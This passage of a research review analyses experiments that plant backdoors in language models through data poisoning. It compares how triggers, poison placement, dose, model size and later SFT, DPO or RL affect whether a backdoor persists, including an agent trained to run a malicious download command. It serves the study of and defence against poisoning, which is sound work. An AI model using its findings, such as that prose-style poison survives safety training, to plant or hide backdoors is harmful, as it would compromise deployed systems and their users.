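The 1.7B model's measured ASR was 2.9% after pretraining and about nineteen times as high after clean SFT, which taught the model the chat format of the test prompts. A researcher who tested it only after pretraining would have missed most of the danger. Hu and colleagues had deliberately kept the chat format out of the poisoned documents, since a real attacker wouldn't know which format the developer would use.

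After pretraining, the three 4B copies averaged 30.2% but ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%, which puts the remaining one at about 4%. So one copy responded to the trigger in an unfamiliar chat format and two hardly did, though all three were above 83% after SFT. If the researchers had trained only one copy, they could have concluded that SFT made almost no difference or that it created the whole backdoor, depending on which copy they got.

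The later stages may have weakened the backdoor even though the figures after SFT are nearly level, because a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds. If the success rate of a single attempt fell from 50% to 10% on every prompt, the figure in the table would fall only from nearly 100% to about 97%. The single-attempt rates that Hu and colleagues list in an appendix are a better measure of how much DPO and reinforcement learning weakened the backdoor.

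The file-path result also lacks a well-matched test without the trigger. The prompts with file paths were requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a fairly natural response. The prompts without triggers were other shell tasks, and the set written for the rare-string trigger excluded downloads and installations. The poisoned models almost never gave the malicious command on those prompts, but they might have given it on setup requests that named a different company. Repeating the setup requests with another company's name in the path would show how much of the 92.7% depends on the trigger.

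The same mismatch makes it hard to compare the two triggers. The rare string may have done worse because it is a weaker trigger, or because it appeared in tasks where the malicious command made less sense.

Hu and colleagues also lowered the dose for the rare-string trigger in the 4B model. At 0.0005% of the pretraining data, or 2,500 documents, the finished agent still produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and a dose twenty times larger gave only 0.8%, so neither figure is precise.

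### Poison at the start, at the end or mixed in

The order of the data matters even within a single training stage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports fine-tuning experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that usually shuffled the poison among the harmless instructions. Other runs put all the harmful questions, both poisoned and refused, before or after the harmless instructions.

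Poison shuffled among the harmless examples worked best overall. Poison at the end of training was about as effective when there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate stayed constant. When the poison came at the start, the backdoor faded as harmless training continued, and after 100,000 harmless examples the attack success rate was close to zero regardless of the number of poisoned examples.

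Poison placed last lost its advantage when the learning rate fell steadily to zero, as it does in many ordinary fine-tunes. If a 10,000-example run ends with 100 poisoned and 100 refused examples, the learning rate over that final 2% of training averages only 1% of its starting value, so the model barely learns from them. Shuffled poison gave similar results under both schedules.

Shuffled poison is the realistic case for most attackers, because developers normally randomise the order of a dataset. But an attacker who supplies data for a whole stage has a fixed position in the pipeline. An experiment will exaggerate this attack if it puts that stage last and uses a higher learning rate than the developer would use there.

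#### The puzzle at 20 examples

With just 20 poisoned examples, the order had an effect that the researchers could not explain. Poison at the start left a backdoor after all the harmless training, but the same amount at the end failed to plant one. (The paper's captions call early poison "mostly ineffective", so the surviving backdoor was probably noticeable, not strong.)

Both runs used the same data, so either the order or chance caused the difference. The harmless training seems to have made a new backdoor harder to learn but not to have fully erased an existing one. In support of this, the model needed fewer poisoned examples to learn the backdoor at the end of a 1,000-example run than at the end of a 10,000-example run. The researchers suggest that harmless training moves the weights to a point from which the behaviour is harder to learn, but they admit they have no good explanation.

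Batch size is probably part of the reason. With batches of 32, 20 poisoned examples and their 20 refusals fill little more than one batch. The model therefore gets only one or two updates from the poison when it comes in a block, but the same examples can affect as many as 20 updates when they are shuffled through the dataset. In the Pythia experiments, models also needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained more of them, so the team suspected that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn a backdoor.

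That would explain why shuffling beats a block at the end, but not why a block at the start also beats one at the end. The optimizer might explain some of the remaining difference. Adam, the usual choice for fine-tuning, spreads the effect of each gradient over several updates and normally applies only about a tenth of it in the first. If the researchers used Adam, ending a run right after the poison would have cut off much of the poison's effect. This is a guess, and it wouldn't explain why a longer harmless run made late poison harder to learn.

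An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding a few hundred harmless examples after the late poison. If the backdoor then appeared, the optimizer would be the likely cause.

### Training directly against the planted behaviour

The same team tried to imitate safety training on models that had a language-switching backdoor. Since German answers stood in for harmful ones, they trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. None of these examples contained the trigger.

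Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo had been trained on 90 and 180 poisoned examples among 10,000. Further training on 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with 100 or more the attack success rate was below 30%, though it did not reach zero. In a poisoned Pythia model, 2,000 corrective examples brought the rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through instruction training on Alpaca.

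These models lost the backdoor much more easily than those in *Sleeper Agents*. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* suggests that GPT-3.5 Turbo may have lost it easily, despite its size, because OpenAI's service probably trained only a small set of added weights. The corrective data also targeted the backdoor's behavior unusually directly. It taught the models not to write German at all, so a model could follow it perfectly and lose the backdoor without learning anything about the trigger. Ordinary safety training is less direct, since the model must still discuss many of the subjects that appear in harmful requests.

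Further pretraining on ordinary text was much slower to remove the backdoor. The researchers added five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's pretraining and finished the original run on clean data. The ASR fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps,

$$\text{ASR}(t) \approx a - b\log t,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. On such a curve, going from 100 steps to 1,000 removes only as much as going from 10 to 100 did. A fast early fall is therefore poor evidence that the backdoor will soon be gone.

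Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Pythia's mistaken responses to phrases that resembled the trigger quickly became rare, while its response to the real trigger faded slowly. Earlier in training, a tester who didn't know the exact trigger would have had a better chance of finding the backdoor.

### Why the experiments disagree

Some comparisons within these papers change one main factor and keep the rest of the training the same, so they are better evidence about causes than comparisons between papers.

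| Source | What the researchers varied | Result after the later training |
|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues | Clean DPO or DPO with 1% poison, after the same poisoned SFT of Qwen 1.7B | 0% or 100% ASR |
| Zhang and colleagues | The planted behaviour, with 0.1% of pretraining data poisoned | Gibberish lasted, harmful answers did not measurably last |
| Hu and colleagues | How the poisoned documents presented the behaviour, in the 4B model with the file-path trigger | 92.7% or 3.2% |
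| Hu and colleagues | Model size, with the same amount of data and the same trigger | 13.1% at 0.6B, 51.9% at 1.7B, 92.7% at 4B |
| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | Order of the examples within one fine-tune | Early poison faded, late poison depended on the learning rate |

(The comparison between behaviours is less exact than the others because each behaviour needed its own measure of success.)

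A natural explanation for the disagreement is that a backdoor disappears when later data trains against the planted behaviour. The jailbreak results mostly fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues used HH-RLHF for both the poison and the safety training, so the later data contained safe answers to requests much like those paired with harmful answers in the poison. Nothing in Hu and colleagues' post-training corrected a false belief about file paths. Their DPO stage used conversations about safety, and their reinforcement learning used ordinary shell tasks.

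It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the effect of early poison in the Llama fine-tune disappeared after training on harmless instructions, which contained no refusals. However, fine-tuning on this kind of data had made Llama refuse more harmless questions in a separate test, so it may have unintentionally strengthened refusals here too.

The kind of behaviour probably also matters because it determines what safety training has to change. A model poisoned to write gibberish already answers ordinary prompts sensibly before safety training, so clean SFT can improve those answers without changing what happens after the trigger. With a jailbreak, safety training has to change how the model responds to harmful requests in general, and that change can easily spread to requests that contain the trigger. This explanation fits what Zhang and colleagues found, but they did not test it.

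Hu and colleagues found that how well a backdoor survived post-training depended heavily on how the poisoned documents presented the behaviour. In one design, the documents imitated chats in which an assistant gave the malicious command. In the other, they stated in ordinary prose that the command belonged with the trigger. Only the prose version remained strong. The researchers suggest that training on clean chats overwrites a learned pattern of replying but not a learned "fact". Zhang and colleagues used poison that imitated chats, so their jailbreak might have lasted longer if the documents had described it in prose, although a fixed command is much easier to state as a fact than a general willingness to help with crimes.

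The amount of poison also differs between experiments. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents when they poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, while Sanderson and colleagues used 90 poisoned examples in SFT. The larger dose could explain why the pretraining poison lasted longer just as well as the training stage could, so these two papers don't establish which one is responsible.

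Model size helps explain differences within some experiments but not between them. Larger models kept more of the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* and in the agents built by Hu and colleagues, although individual 0.6B and 1.7B agents overlapped. Zhang and colleagues found a clear size effect only for leaking prompts. But size cannot explain why clean DPO removed the SFT backdoor from 8B models while Hu and colleagues' 0.6B agents still had an average ASR of 13.1% after every stage.

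The experiments also differ in how much later training they ran. Hu and colleagues gave their agents three passes of DPO over 9,369 pairs in batches of 128, which is about 220 updates. If Sanderson and colleagues used the whole harmlessness dataset, their DPO stage had about 2,700 updates, with a learning rate five times as high. The agents' backdoor therefore survived a much milder test than the SFT backdoor faced. Running the longer DPO stage on the finished agents would show whether their backdoor survived because it was durable or because the training was light, and would require no new pretraining.
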